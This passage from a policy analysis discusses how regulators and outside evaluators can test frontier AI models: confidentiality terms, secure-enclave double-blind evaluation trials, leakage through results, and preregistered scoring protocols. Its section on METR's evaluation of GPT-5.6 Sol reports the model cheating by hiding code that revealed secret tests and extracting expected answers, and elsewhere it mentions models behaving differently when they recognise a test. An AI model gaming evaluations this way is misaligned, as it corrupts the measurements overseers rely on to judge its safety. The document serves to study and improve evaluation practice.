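The product's maker never signed the agreement. If the terms allowed the regulator and Calder to share information only with each other, the one company able to repair the flaw wouldn't hear about it. The cyber agency needs to know quickly too, but it may have links to an intelligence service that would like to keep the flaw for its own use. The agreement should let the agency use the information only for defence, and allow it to warn foreign counterparts whose hospitals have the same product.

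Calder needs the transcript to find out how its model did this, but reading it will reveal one of the regulator's questions. The regulator should share the transcript anyway and retire that question, but it has no reason to give Calder the rest of the test.

The hardest argument would probably be about the public report. Calder could argue that even the existence of Calder-9 is a trade secret, especially if it decides not to release the model. It has a fair claim to keep the code name and launch date private. Its claim to keep the finding private is weaker, because its own staff may keep using the model internally. Security researchers commonly set a deadline of ninety days. If the hospitals still hadn't installed the repair by then, the regulator could publish the finding and name the product later.

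If Calder insisted on releasing the model unchanged, a regulator could use its legal powers. A government institute without those powers would have to rely on Calder's board, other authorities and an earlier public warning. Its agreement would therefore need to permit that warning explicitly.

### Does confidentiality protect companies from scrutiny?

Critics can argue that all these terms mainly benefit developers. A company can advertise that independent experts tested its model while a contract stops the experts from telling anyone what they found. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* describes a workshop where Rumman Chowdhury, the chief executive of Humane Intelligence, criticised the usual practice, in which companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". Outside tests with secret results would only partly improve on that.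 The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says its members use outside assessments "where appropriate", which lets developers decide when to use them.

The pressure on evaluators can also be indirect. Adan and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people who depend on a company's infrastructure face pressure even without explicit censorship. In their own study of twelve African evaluation projects, teams that designed a test but didn't control the computers, money or model access behind it had at most partial independence. Most of those projects didn't involve secret frontier models, and the study relied on published documents, so it can't show how often evaluators censor themselves. But a team that tests a model on the developer's servers is in a similar position.

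Without confidentiality, a test would usually be shallower. Hurel and colleagues found that developers restrict access because of security worries, and no sensible company would let outsiders fine-tune its best model without rules on what they could take away. The public also has little use for much of what an agreement protects. People can judge whether a regulator acted on a dangerous finding without the weights or the test questions. Hurel and colleagues also recommend that security concerns should not impede evaluations critical to safety.

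This reply justifies secrecy about weights, code, questions and attack methods, but not about the fact that a test took place, how much access the evaluator had, what it concluded or whether the developer fixed the problem. An agreement can make those four facts public in every case and require the developer to justify each redaction of anything else. It could also forbid the developer to mention the test in its advertising unless the report is available. A developer with nothing to hide could easily accept these terms, so a regulator would learn something from how a developer responds to them during negotiations.

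No contract can completely remove an evaluator's fear of losing access next time. A regulator with the legal power to demand another test has much less to fear, unless its technical work relies on private evaluators who fear losing access themselves.

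## Can a test run without either side seeing the other's secrets?

A confidentiality agreement depends on people keeping their word, so engineers have looked for ways to run a test on a machine that neither side can see into. The most developed method uses secure enclaves, and evaluators tried it on language models in 2024 and 2026.

### How an enclave works

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer's processor and memory, isolated from the rest of the machine, as Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* explains. A company that rents computers from a cloud provider can use an enclave to make it much harder for the provider to read the company's data during processing, or to run a different program from the one the company requested and send back false results.

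The chip creates a key each time an enclave starts, uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, and destroys the key when the enclave stops.

The enclave uses attestation to show which program it is running. The manufacturer builds a secret number into each chip and publishes a certificate that lets anyone recognise that chip's signature. As each piece of software loads, the system computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the software does. The customer requests a report of these hashes and includes a fresh random number in the request, so that nobody can reply with an old report. The chip signs the hashes, and the customer compares them with those of the software it agreed to. If they all match, the customer sends its data.

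The fingerprint is useful only if the customer knows what the software does. Ideally, the source code is public and anyone can rebuild the program and get the same fingerprint. Otherwise, a program that secretly sent the data to someone else could still pass the check.

This protects one customer from a cloud provider, but in a model test two parties each want to hide something from the other. *Double Blind Evals* explains the extra step using the example of two millionaires who want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on a short program that compares the balances, names the richer person, deletes everything and shuts down. Both check that the enclave is running this program before they send their balances.

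A model test is more complicated because the code can be secret too. Both the developer's program for running the model and the evaluator's scoring program may contain trade secrets. *Double Blind Evals* solves this by letting each side black out parts of its code, provided the hidden parts use only approved functions, which perform calculations and can't reach the network. A separate tool checks that the hidden lines have no way to send the questions out, so an evaluator can approve code it can't fully read.

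With PySyft, OpenMined's software, a test goes like this:

1. One party rents and starts the enclave. It can switch the enclave off but gets no other special powers.
2. Both parties request the attestation report and check it.
3. If necessary, each side shares a fake model or fake questions so that the other can write code that fits.
4. The developer sends its weights and code to the enclave over an encrypted connection, and the evaluator does the same with its questions and code.
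5. Each side reviews the other's code, with the permitted parts blacked out, and approves it.
6. The enclave runs the test and sends the agreed output to one or both parties.

### The 2024 trial

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the 2024 trial. GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's real secrets, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public dataset, stood in for AISI's.

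Anthropic and AISI each set up a server with its own file and a fake copy of it. A researcher could write the test code using the fake copies, and both organisations then reviewed and signed the code. The servers sent the real files to an enclave in Microsoft's cloud. The enclave used an NVIDIA H100, a chip for running AI models. It ran the test, sent the result to the researcher and shut down.

The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on a single call. Moving the files, running the test and delivering the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent the rest preparing and approving the computation. Trask and colleagues also meant to judge the method by how long each organisation took to authorise the trial, but they don't report those times. Code for a serious evaluation would probably take longer to review.

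The trial showed that two organisations could complete the procedure together, but left several problems unsolved. The researcher could see the model's full architecture, which was harmless with GPT-2 but would be unacceptable to many developers of closed models. The trial used a tiny model and very little data. Trask and colleagues warned that in a larger cluster, the timing of messages between chips might reveal proprietary details. Participants also found the security information too technical and wanted something as simple as the padlock in a web browser.

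### The 2026 trial

On 27 August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, announced a trial in which both sides had real secrets. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a model with private weights. Two organisations tested it separately:

- The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Miles Brundage heads, used unreleased prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons.
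- Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts, designed to bring out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

AVERI's prompts came from a reserve that no model had processed. They covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The test ran in Google's cloud on a single H100 GPU. AVERI encrypted the prompts before the test, then decrypted the model's answers and had its own staff judge them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI then gave Google a confidential report with a qualitative assessment and some small-scale quantitative results.

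Nobody published a safety score, perhaps partly because MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* forbid anyone to publish AILuminate results except the official ones MLCommons releases. A regulator that borrows a private benchmark should check for such rules before the test, since it may need to publish the result.

*Double Blind Evals*, the joint technical report on the trial, also omits the number of prompts, the running cost and how long the preparations took. It gives the benchmark version as 1.0 in one place and 1.4 in another, and it describes the Singapore test only briefly. It says enclaves slow computation by less than 5%, but that figure comes from NVIDIA's 2023 measurements, and the report gives none from the trial. According to the report, the human work of legal agreements and code review was a bigger burden than the slowdown. A regulator planning a similar test could therefore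 expect delays at those stages but could not estimate their length from the report.

### What AVERI still had to trust

The trial fell short of its design. Running Gemini entirely on open-source functions would have taken too much engineering, so some of Google's proprietary code stayed in the system. AVERI could not inspect all of that code or check it against the approved list. Google told AVERI about this, and AVERI accepted it.

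AVERI also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system and compare fingerprints, because each build requires private signing keys. The source code is open and outsiders have validated the build process, but that gives weaker assurance than reproducing the exact software. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report.

The usual argument for enclaves is that the cloud provider and the chip maker would have to collude to steal the data, and they have little reason to. In this trial, however, the cloud provider, Google, had also developed the model, so it had the most to gain from seeing the prompts. Google would still have risked its reputation as a cloud provider by breaking its own security for one set of prompts, and nothing suggests that it did. But Isaac and colleagues go too far when they say Google "cannot see" the prompts. AVERI had good technical protection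 against ordinary access and accidental logging, but it still had to trust Google not to subvert the system.

The 2024 trial avoided some of this conflict of interest by using Microsoft's cloud. But the developer of a frontier model might be very reluctant to put its weights on a competitor's computers.

The published accounts of how the trial worked also come from its participants. Half of the technical report's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation, and its first author, Andrew Trask, lists both Google and OpenMined. AVERI took no payment for the work, according to MINT Research, although it accepts API credits from Google DeepMind and other developers.

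### What independent security reviews found

Security firms' reviews of similar systems have been fairly encouraging. CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* examined the family of Google cloud machines used in the 2026 trial, with the same type of Intel protection and NVIDIA chip. It found that the basic isolation and attestation worked as intended, but that the source code for some firmware was unavailable and that using services run by the vendors meant trusting more parties.

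Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* covers Meta's system for running AI features, such as message summaries, on private messages. (A TEE, or trusted execution environment, is another name for an enclave.) The auditors found 28 issues before launch, eight of them high-severity. Some would have allowed a compromised system to pass the attestation check. Meta fully resolved 16 issues, partly resolved four, and left eight minor ones unresolved. Trail of Bits attributes the issues to how Meta built and deployed the system, not to the basic idea of enclaves, and expects other teams to make similar mistakes.

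The scope of a review matters as much as its length. NCC Group (2025) spent 100 person-days on Google's Private AI Compute, a cloud system for running AI on users' data, but did not examine the underlying confidential computing platform. A developer could truthfully tell a regulator that independent experts had reviewed such a system, even if they had not examined the part the regulator most wanted to know about.

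Physical access is another weakness. Trail of Bits notes that researchers have published physical attacks on AMD's and Intel's enclave technology. If the developer owns the building where the test runs, the evaluator also has to trust the developer not to tamper with the machine. A neutral data centre would reduce this risk, but the developer would have to agree to send its weights there.

### What can leak through the results

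Even a perfect enclave has to release some result for the test to be useful. If the parties agree to release only one whole-number score between 0 and 100, very little can leak, because it contains less than seven bits of information. Arms-control researchers use the same principle in "information barriers", which are meant to confirm a fact about a warhead without revealing its design.

A single number is often too little to judge a model, though. The method diagram in *Double Blind Evals* shows only aggregate figures leaving the enclave, but AVERI received the model's answers so that its staff could judge them. A thousand answers of 500 words each would come to about three megabytes. This is far too little to contain the weights of a large model, but it could reveal smaller secrets, such as the developer's hidden instructions to the model. The parties should therefore limit the number and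 length of the answers that leave the enclave.

The questions can leak too. A developer that receives a score for each topic learns what the test covers, and one that receives sample answers can often guess the questions. A developer that receives raw output could also write its hidden code to smuggle questions out in that output. It is safer to do as AVERI did and send the answers only to the evaluator, who then writes a report for the developer.

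A developer can learn from the score alone if it can repeat the test often enough. It could try many versions of a model and keep the one that scores best, without seeing a question. *Double Blind Evals* cites a study of this problem on a public leaderboard, where one company, identified by MINT Research as Meta, tested 27 private versions of its model and published the best result. An agreement for a double-blind test should therefore limit the number of runs and require the developer to disclose every version it submits.

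### Secret questions can still be bad questions

Keeping test questions secret helps prevent contamination, where the model has seen the questions before the test, but it doesn't make the questions better. A test of whether a model refuses obviously harmful requests is weak evidence of whether it would help someone who hid their intentions, however well the evaluator guards the prompts.

MLCommons warns that a good result on its benchmark doesn't mean a model is safe, that its prompts are artificial ones written by experts, and that scores can vary considerably with the choice of prompts. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says more generally in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to know whether results apply outside the test setting.

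Max Fenkell of Scale AI told FedScoop that keeping test data away from models lets people trust the results. Secrecy does remove one reason for distrust, but it can also make mistakes harder to find. If the scoring key had wrong answers for 50 of 500 questions, a developer that saw only the total score couldn't tell. The regulator could ask independent experts to check the questions under a confidentiality agreement before the test.

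### From a small model to a frontier agent

OpenMined calls Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite "frontier-class", which is generous. Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Jun 2025)* dates the model to June 2025, so it was over a year old when Google announced the trial. Google had promoted it as the fastest and cheapest model in its family.

Larger models need many chips. At one byte per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about 1,000 gigabytes, so holding them would require at least 13 of the 80-gigabyte chips used in the trial. The chips would need encrypted connections to each other, and the timing problem that Trask and colleagues raised would become more serious. *Double Blind Evals* names a test across many machines as the next milestone.

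Agents are even harder to test, because an enclave protects secrets partly by restricting outside connections, while an agent needs websites, files or other computers to work with. Evaluators could simulate these inside the enclave, but both sides would have more software to check. *Double Blind Evals* speculates that an enclave could shut down automatically if a model tampered with its own test environment. But the attestation the paper describes measures software as it loads, so the enclave would need another mechanism to detect later changes.

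Neither trial involved white-box work. In principle, the evaluator's code could read a model's activations inside the enclave and release only a summary. The developer would first have to decide whether that summary revealed too much about the model's design, which is harder than deciding whether to release ordinary answers. Fine-tuning would also require more computing power, and the parties would have more code to approve.

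Both parties must approve the code, so an unwilling company could block a regulator's test by refusing. It could also keep asking for more time to review the code, and the regulator might struggle to tell caution from obstruction. Legal powers to set a deadline and penalize the company for missing it could help.

The regulator would also need to know that the developer had submitted the model its customers use. Because the evaluator can't see the weights, the developer could submit a better-behaved version instead. A fingerprint of the weights would let the regulator check later whether the developer had swapped the file, but the regulator would still need evidence that the public service ran on that file. Google had little reason to cheat in a trial it had volunteered for, but a company facing a fine would have more.

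### The American research agreement

CAISI signed a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) with OpenMined in March 2026, five months before Google announced its trial. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), the two organizations will study ways to test AI systems when the data, models or benchmarks have to stay confidential, including for national security reasons. They plan to use PySyft, and the results should inform voluntary standards.

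The announcement doesn't name a developer, a model or a date for a test. Its examples of what evaluators might measure are effects on the workforce and productivity, which are much less sensitive than weapons skills. The agreement could still help a later pilot by making the method easier to use, but it doesn't give CAISI access to any company's model.

Medical use may also help confidential computing mature. Mitchell (2026), in *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests*, reports that a platform for testing medical AI on patient data now uses Google's confidential computing to hide both the data and the model's code. Hospitals have their own strong reasons to protect records, so regulators may not have to pay for all of the development.

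### Two simpler options

Testing in a supervised room at the developer's site needs no new technology. The evaluator works on the developer's computers and leaves with only the notes or results the parties have agreed on. The weights stay on site, and the evaluator can use the largest models, look at internals and question engineers. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in worked at OpenAI's offices and reconstructed the agents' message board from about 1,300 transcripts. However, according to MINT Research, the scope they agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour had arisen during training.

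The room protects the test questions less well, because the evaluator has to enter them into the developer's system and can't easily tell what that system records. Supervisors may also see the screen.

A contractual ban on logging is simpler still, because the evaluator tests the model remotely and the developer promises not to store the questions or answers. Isaac and colleagues say that such promises and other contractual safeguards have "long kept external test prompts confidential", which weakens the case for urgently replacing them. *Double Blind Evals* argues that these safeguards can't rule out accidents, but it gives no example of an outside evaluator's prompts leaking despite such a ban. The lack of known cases is only slightly reassuring, since an evaluator might never find out about a leak.

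| | Secure enclave | Supervised room | Ban on logging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection of the weights | Strong if the enclave is sound | Strong; they stay where they are | Strong; they stay where they are |
| Protection of the questions | Strong if the enclave and code are sound | Depends on the developer's systems and staff | Depends on the developer's promise |
| What the evaluator can check | Much of the software | What it sees on site | Very little |
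| Suitable tests today | Fixed questions on a smaller model | Almost any test the developer permits | Any test the remote access permits |
| Main burden | Legal work and code review | Staff time and travel | Trust in the developer |

A trusted public body could also run the tests, as NIST does in its new programme, which uses hidden test data. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* reports that the programme begins with models that handle images and text, and that developers receive scores and comparisons. This suits a developer willing to trust NIST with its model, but the owner of a closed frontier model might prefer not to share the weights.

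For a first pilot, a supervised room would be best for white-box tests, and a ban on logging would be good enough for questions that are easy to replace. The regulator could reserve the enclave for a small set of questions that would be hard to replace or dangerous if leaked, and run them on a model that fits inside it.

The pilot could also test whether the developer keeps its promise not to log the questions. The regulator would randomly split an unpublished question set in two, send one half to the model under the logging ban, and withhold the other. If the developer's next model did much better on the half that was sent than on the half that was withheld, the regulator would have reason to suspect a leak. With only a few hundred questions, this test would probably detect a large leak but miss a small one.

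## What must be agreed about a test before it begins?

Even if the parties protect their secrets well, the developer can still reject the score. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) describes a familiar frustration among researchers, in which two papers report different scores for the same model on the same benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) and nobody can tell why. One team may have used different settings, other software around the model or only part of the benchmark. In a dispute over a fine or a delayed release, each side would choose the score that supported its case.

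Completing a written evaluation protocol before anyone sees a result should keep evaluators from choosing their questions and criteria to fit what they have already found. Scientists call this practice preregistration, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it for AI audits for that reason.

### What the protocol contains

In an invented example, a developer claims that its new model is no better at breaking into computer networks than a junior security analyst with ordinary tools. The regulator has an unpublished set of intrusion tasks, and junior analysts completed 18% of them. The protocol might look like this:

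| Item | Example | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Claim under test | Working alone, the model completes less than 18% of tasks of this type | The developer makes the claim; the regulator puts it in testable form |
| Model version | The version planned for release, with a fingerprint of its weights | The developer supplies it; the regulator checks it |
| Safeguards | Off, using a helpful-only version | Regulator |
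| Tools and computing budget | A command line, no internet, a fixed amount of text per attempt | Regulator, after hearing the developer |
| Elicitation effort | Ten working days of tuning on practice tasks | Regulator; the developer recommends settings |
| Tasks | 400 unpublished tasks covering five named types of intrusion | Regulator, after independent experts have checked them |
| Number of runs | One scored attempt per task | Regulator, using a calculation the developer can repeat |
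| Human comparison | Junior analysts with the same tools and eight hours per task | Both agree on who is comparable |
| Scoring | A program checks whether the model reached a hidden file | Both |
| Failed runs | Repeat crashes once; count refusals, timeouts and cheating as failures; security experts also review the cheating | Both |
| Trigger | Below 18% with 95% confidence, the claim stands; above it, the regulator orders new safeguards; otherwise, the result is undecided | Regulator, within its legal powers |

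The developer knows the model best, so it should supply the facts and advise on settings. It shouldn't have the final say on safeguards, tools or effort, because a restrictive choice on any of these would make the model look weaker. Both sides need to agree on how to score results and handle failed runs, since whichever side dislikes the result will dispute those rules. In Europe, the Commission could impose most of the protocol alone, whereas a government institute would need the developer's consent.

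A developer may also refuse access to an item, such as the helpful-only version. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification. The protocol should state this before the test, so that the developer knows the consequence of refusing.

The claim should be narrow. A low score on network intrusion wouldn't show that the model is bad at writing fraudulent emails, so the regulator shouldn't report it as a finding about "cyber risk" in general. The 18% is only an estimate, because a different group of analysts might have done better. The parties can agree to treat it as a fixed limit, but they should test enough analysts to make the estimate reliable.

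### Is it the right model?

The protocol should name each model version to be tested and state which version each result will come from, because a product name can cover more than one version. For its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received two versions from OpenAI, the final one and a "railfree" one, both through an API.

The model can also change after the parties have specified it. Brundage and colleagues found that companies frequently update their systems without giving outside evaluators access to reassess them. A company may also run the same weights differently, for example by quantising them to save money. Quantisation stores the weights with less numerical precision and can make the model perform worse. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of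 government institutes, warns that evaluators who look at the average score may miss such a change.

The developer could sign a statement giving the fingerprint of the weights and the settings it uses to run them, and promise to announce any change. The regulator can partly check this promise by asking the same harmless questions every day. Language models can answer the same question differently even at the setting meant to remove randomness, so a single changed answer wouldn't show that the developer had changed anything. A shift across a hundred questions would justify asking the developer what happened. After release, the regulator could also ask the public service the same questions, although different safeguards might change some answers.

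The protocol also has to define which changes require restarting the scored runs. A reasonable rule is that any change to the weights does, while a repair to the login page doesn't.

### How hard should the evaluator try?

Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's full ability. After the test, the regulator may complain that there was too little time for elicitation, and the developer may complain that evaluators adjusted their prompts until the prompts happened to fit the test questions.

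The International Network deals with the developer's complaint by splitting the tasks into three groups. Evaluators explore with two to five tasks and use a larger group to tune prompts and settings. They run the final group after tuning is complete and report only that score. As a starting point, the network suggests using 70% to 80% of the tasks for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final score.

A regulator should be careful with those percentages, which would leave only 100 to 150 of 500 tasks for the final score. To keep 400, it would need about 1,300 to 2,000 tasks, and unpublished intrusion tasks are expensive to write. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and accepts that the absolute number of tasks matters more. A regulator with 500 tasks could reasonably tune on 100 and keep 400 for the score.

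OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up its Codex harness, the software that lets the model use tools and work through a task in steps. A protocol could require the developer to provide such a guide and its recommended settings on the first day. The regulator should still try its own settings, in case the developer's advice is poor.

### Secret questions, open method

Students usually know the syllabus and the marking scheme before an exam, but not the questions, and a developer can have similar information before a test. It needs to know the types of task, the tools, the scoring and the limit, and it should see a few sample tasks that the regulator won't use again. It can then object to the method before the result is known.

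The regulator should withhold the rest so that the developer can't tune the model to it. Corporate Compliance Insights cites a NIST draft that applies Goodhart's law to AI evaluation. Under this law, a measure can stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. Even a list of task types gives some help to a developer that wants its model to fail them, but the developer needs that list to contest the method at all.

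The developer may worry that the regulator will replace easy questions with harder ones after seeing early results. To rule this out, the regulator can give the developer a fingerprint of the whole question set before the test. The fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the questions, but an independent expert can use it later to confirm that the regulator used the same file. The regulator can also add canary data, which are distinctive strings that help it detect whether someone has trained a model on the test.

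### How many tasks are enough?

Suppose the model completes 12 of 100 tasks. Its score of 12% looks comfortably below the limit of 18%, but another 100 tasks of the same kind might have given a score of 8% or 17%. A confidence interval is a range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, includes every true rate *p* for which

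|observed rate − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

where *n* is the number of tasks and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. The right-hand side is roughly how far chance alone could move the score if *p* were the true rate. For a true rate of 18% and 100 tasks, that is 7.5 percentage points. The observed score is only 6 points lower, so chance could explain the gap. The full interval runs from about 7% to 20%, and the model hasn't clearly met the limit.

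If the model completes 48 of 400 tasks, its score is still 12%, but chance would now account for only about 3.8 points. The interval runs from about 9% to 16%, so a true rate of 18% no longer fits the result, and the model meets the limit.

The parties can work out all the possible verdicts before the test:

| Verdict | Successes in 100 tasks | Successes in 400 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The claim stands | 10 or fewer | 56 or fewer |
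| Undecided | 11 to 25 | 57 to 87 |
| The claim fails | 26 or more | 88 or more |
| Chance of clearing a model whose true rate is 12% | About 33% | About 90% |

A developer that believes its model's rate is 12% should therefore want the longer test, because with 100 tasks it would have only a one-in-three chance of proving its claim.

The protocol should also state the confidence level and the rule for an undecided result. For 12 successes out of 100, an 80% interval is about 8% to 17%, which would clear the model. If the regulator keeps adding tasks until the interval gives a clear answer, the repeated checks make a wrong answer by chance more likely. The parties could allow one extension of a fixed size and use a stricter interval to compensate.

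These calculations assume that the results are independent, so each one adds new information about the model's overall success rate. Suppose the 400 results came from 100 tasks that the model attempted four times each, and all four attempts at a task gave the same result. The 48 successes would then come from 12 tasks, the repeats would add no information, and the correct interval would again be about 7% to 20%.

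Real models fall in between. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on tests of 14 frontier models, in which the same agent often succeeded on one attempt at a task and failed on another. A common correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of runs per task and *r* measures how similar the results on one task are, from 0 to 1. With four runs per task and *r* at 0.5, 400 runs count as 160 independent ones. The upper end of the interval is then just below 18%, and a slightly higher *r* would put it over the limit. Near-copies of a task cause the same problem, so the experts who check the questions should look for them.

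In its statistical report AI 800-3, NIST distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark from its accuracy on the wider range of questions the benchmark represents. Repeating the same questions gives a more precise estimate of accuracy on the benchmark, but a precise estimate for the wider range also requires enough different questions. A regulator usually cares about the wider range, because criminals won't limit themselves to the benchmark's tasks.

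A confidence interval accounts only for chance variation, not for weak elicitation, a faulty answer key, or a model that behaves differently because it recognises the test.

### One model, three scores

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows why scoring rules need to be agreed first. METR estimated the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. The time horizon doesn't measure how long the model can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

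The model often cheated. In one case it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the task's secret tests. In another it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic software, and calculated the result in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
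|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Suppose a regulator had promised to act if the model's time horizon exceeded 50 hours. Under METR's standard rule, the model would be safely below the limit. If the cheating runs were left out, the result would be inconclusive, and if they were counted as successes, the model would be far above the limit. Without a rule agreed in advance, the developer would argue for METR's rule and a worried regulator would argue for counting the runs as successes, and both could give respectable reasons.

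METR had a rule but still didn't consider any of the three numbers robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores from OpenAI to judge that the model wasn't significantly beyond the state of the art. An agreed rule prevents the parties from choosing a convenient score, but it can't make the results of a flawed test reliable. The protocol should therefore set a condition for voiding the test, such as cheating in more than a tenth of runs, and specify who pays to repair and repeat it.

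How cheating should be treated also depends on the claim. If the regulator wants to know whether a model can do honest programming work, a stolen answer is a failure. In the invented intrusion test, a model that breaks into the scoring system has shown some of the skill being tested, so the protocol sends cheating runs to security experts even though it scores them as failures.

Evaluators can reduce cheating before a test begins. NIST's CAISI suggests closing loopholes in tasks, stating the rules clearly in the prompt and standardising what agents may do in each benchmark. It also advises evaluators to check transcripts for cheating, with help from AI tools. METR believes the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the final wording should be part of the protocol.

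Smaller scoring choices, such as the number of attempts allowed, can matter almost as much. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* explains that the institute's main statistic in pre-release testing is the share of tasks a model solves at least once in a given number of attempts. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, it has about a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten. Allowing ten attempts would be reasonable if an attacker could retry unnoticed, but it would overstate the chance of success if the first mistake set off an alarm.

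The parties also need to agree on how to score crashed runs, because agent tests depend on a lot of software that can break. Suppose a model completes 12 of 100 tasks and ten of the other runs crash. Its score is 12% if the crashes count as failures and 13.3% if the evaluator drops them. If all ten succeeded when repeated, the score would be 22%, so repeating them is worthwhile.

### What happened when institutes shared their methods

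In the three joint tests that Adan and colleagues studied, the International Network was also trying to agree on methods. In the first, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. They looked at its academic knowledge, its use of several languages and whether it invented facts when answering from a supplied text.

Singapore led the second test, in early 2025, which covered two open models in ten languages. The participants used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts and had people and an AI model grade the answers. The models' safeguards worked better in some languages than others, and so did the AI grader. The participants had agreed on five types of harm, but the graders did not apply them consistently. In its report, the network recommended translations that fit the local culture, more thorough testing of the AI grader's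 instructions, and clearer guidelines for the human graders.

The third exercise, later that year, tested AI agents and covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks. Because agent testing was so new, the institutes concentrated more on problems with the method than on the models' scores. That choice also makes sense for a pilot. But these exercises mainly show whether evaluators can agree with each other. No regulatory decision depended on the results, so developers had little reason to dispute the scoring.

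Five organisations submitted seven AI applications to NIST's ARIA pilot, according to *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025). The tasks were harmless substitutes for real risks. An application that discussed a television series without revealing later episodes stood in for a model that had to protect dangerous biological information. The other two tasks were planning meals and planning trips. NIST tested the applications with scripted questions, with people who tried to make them break their rules, and with people using them normally.

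NIST's *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus et al., 2024) required each application to return to the same starting state, which could not change during testing. "Test packets" defined safe and unsafe behaviour. In the television task, for example, the application had to provide anything from before a cut-off episode on request and hide everything after it. NIST would name all participants in its report, and participants could not advertise their involvement or make claims about performance.

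Graders still found it hard to decide whether an application had broken its rules. Before calibration, they answered yes 185 times, no 445 times and "unable to determine" 111 times, so violations made up 29% of the clear answers. After calibration, NIST (2025) reports 49 yes answers and 218 no answers, which lowers the share to 18%. The calibrated set is much smaller, so better grading may not explain the whole difference. But a regulator with a 25% limit on violations would have reached opposite conclusions from the two sets.

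How evaluators combined scores also made a large difference. One meal planner had a risk score of 6.30 out of 10 on scripted questions, 3.39 with hostile testers and 2.80 in normal use. Its overall score was the highest of the three, 6.30, but their average would have been about 4.2. NIST matched individual questions to the quality it wanted to measure only after the testing, and plans to do this during design in future. In a pilot that could end in penalties, matching them afterwards would give the developer a strong reason to reject the result.

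### What current guidance settles

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents AI 800-2, a voluntary guide that the agency issued as a draft in January 2026. It covers tests in which software gives a model a set of tasks and grades the answers. The draft's three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST accepted comments until 31 March, and the International Network based its July guidance on the draft.

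Both are useful for the middle rows of the protocol. The network, for instance, tells evaluators to keep complete logs, record the exact version of the test code and check automatic grading against human judgement. It does not cover several kinds of test that a regulator would want, including attacks on safeguards and studies of how much a model helps a human user. It also does not cover how to interpret results, so a regulator must write the trigger without the network's guidance.

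The Princeton researchers wanted NIST to go further and make repeated runs a basic requirement. They ran each task five times and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy in models released between early 2024 and late 2025. Errors in a benchmark's answer key also badly distorted their estimates of whether agents could predict their own failures. An agent that succeeds unpredictably is a nuisance for a company buying software, but for a regulator worried about misuse it can be dangerous, because a criminal needs only one success.

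Brundage and colleagues' survey of practice up to December 2025 shows that testing was far from following this guidance. Public reports often left out details of the method. Companies and evaluators usually did not publish a substantive threat model, which describes who might cause harm and how. Some benchmarks were badly made, contaminated or poor measures of the intended ability, and the success of attacks on safeguards depended on the testers' skill. Most assessments examined a system only once. A protocol can correct most of these faults easily, because they come largely from things nobody wrote down, but finding skilled testers will take more effort.

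### Should evaluators be free to leave the protocol?

A fixed protocol lets a regulator compare two developers' models, or this year's model with last year's. It also protects the developer from an evaluator who keeps adding checks until one appears to find a problem. If an evaluator makes 20 independent checks, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64%.

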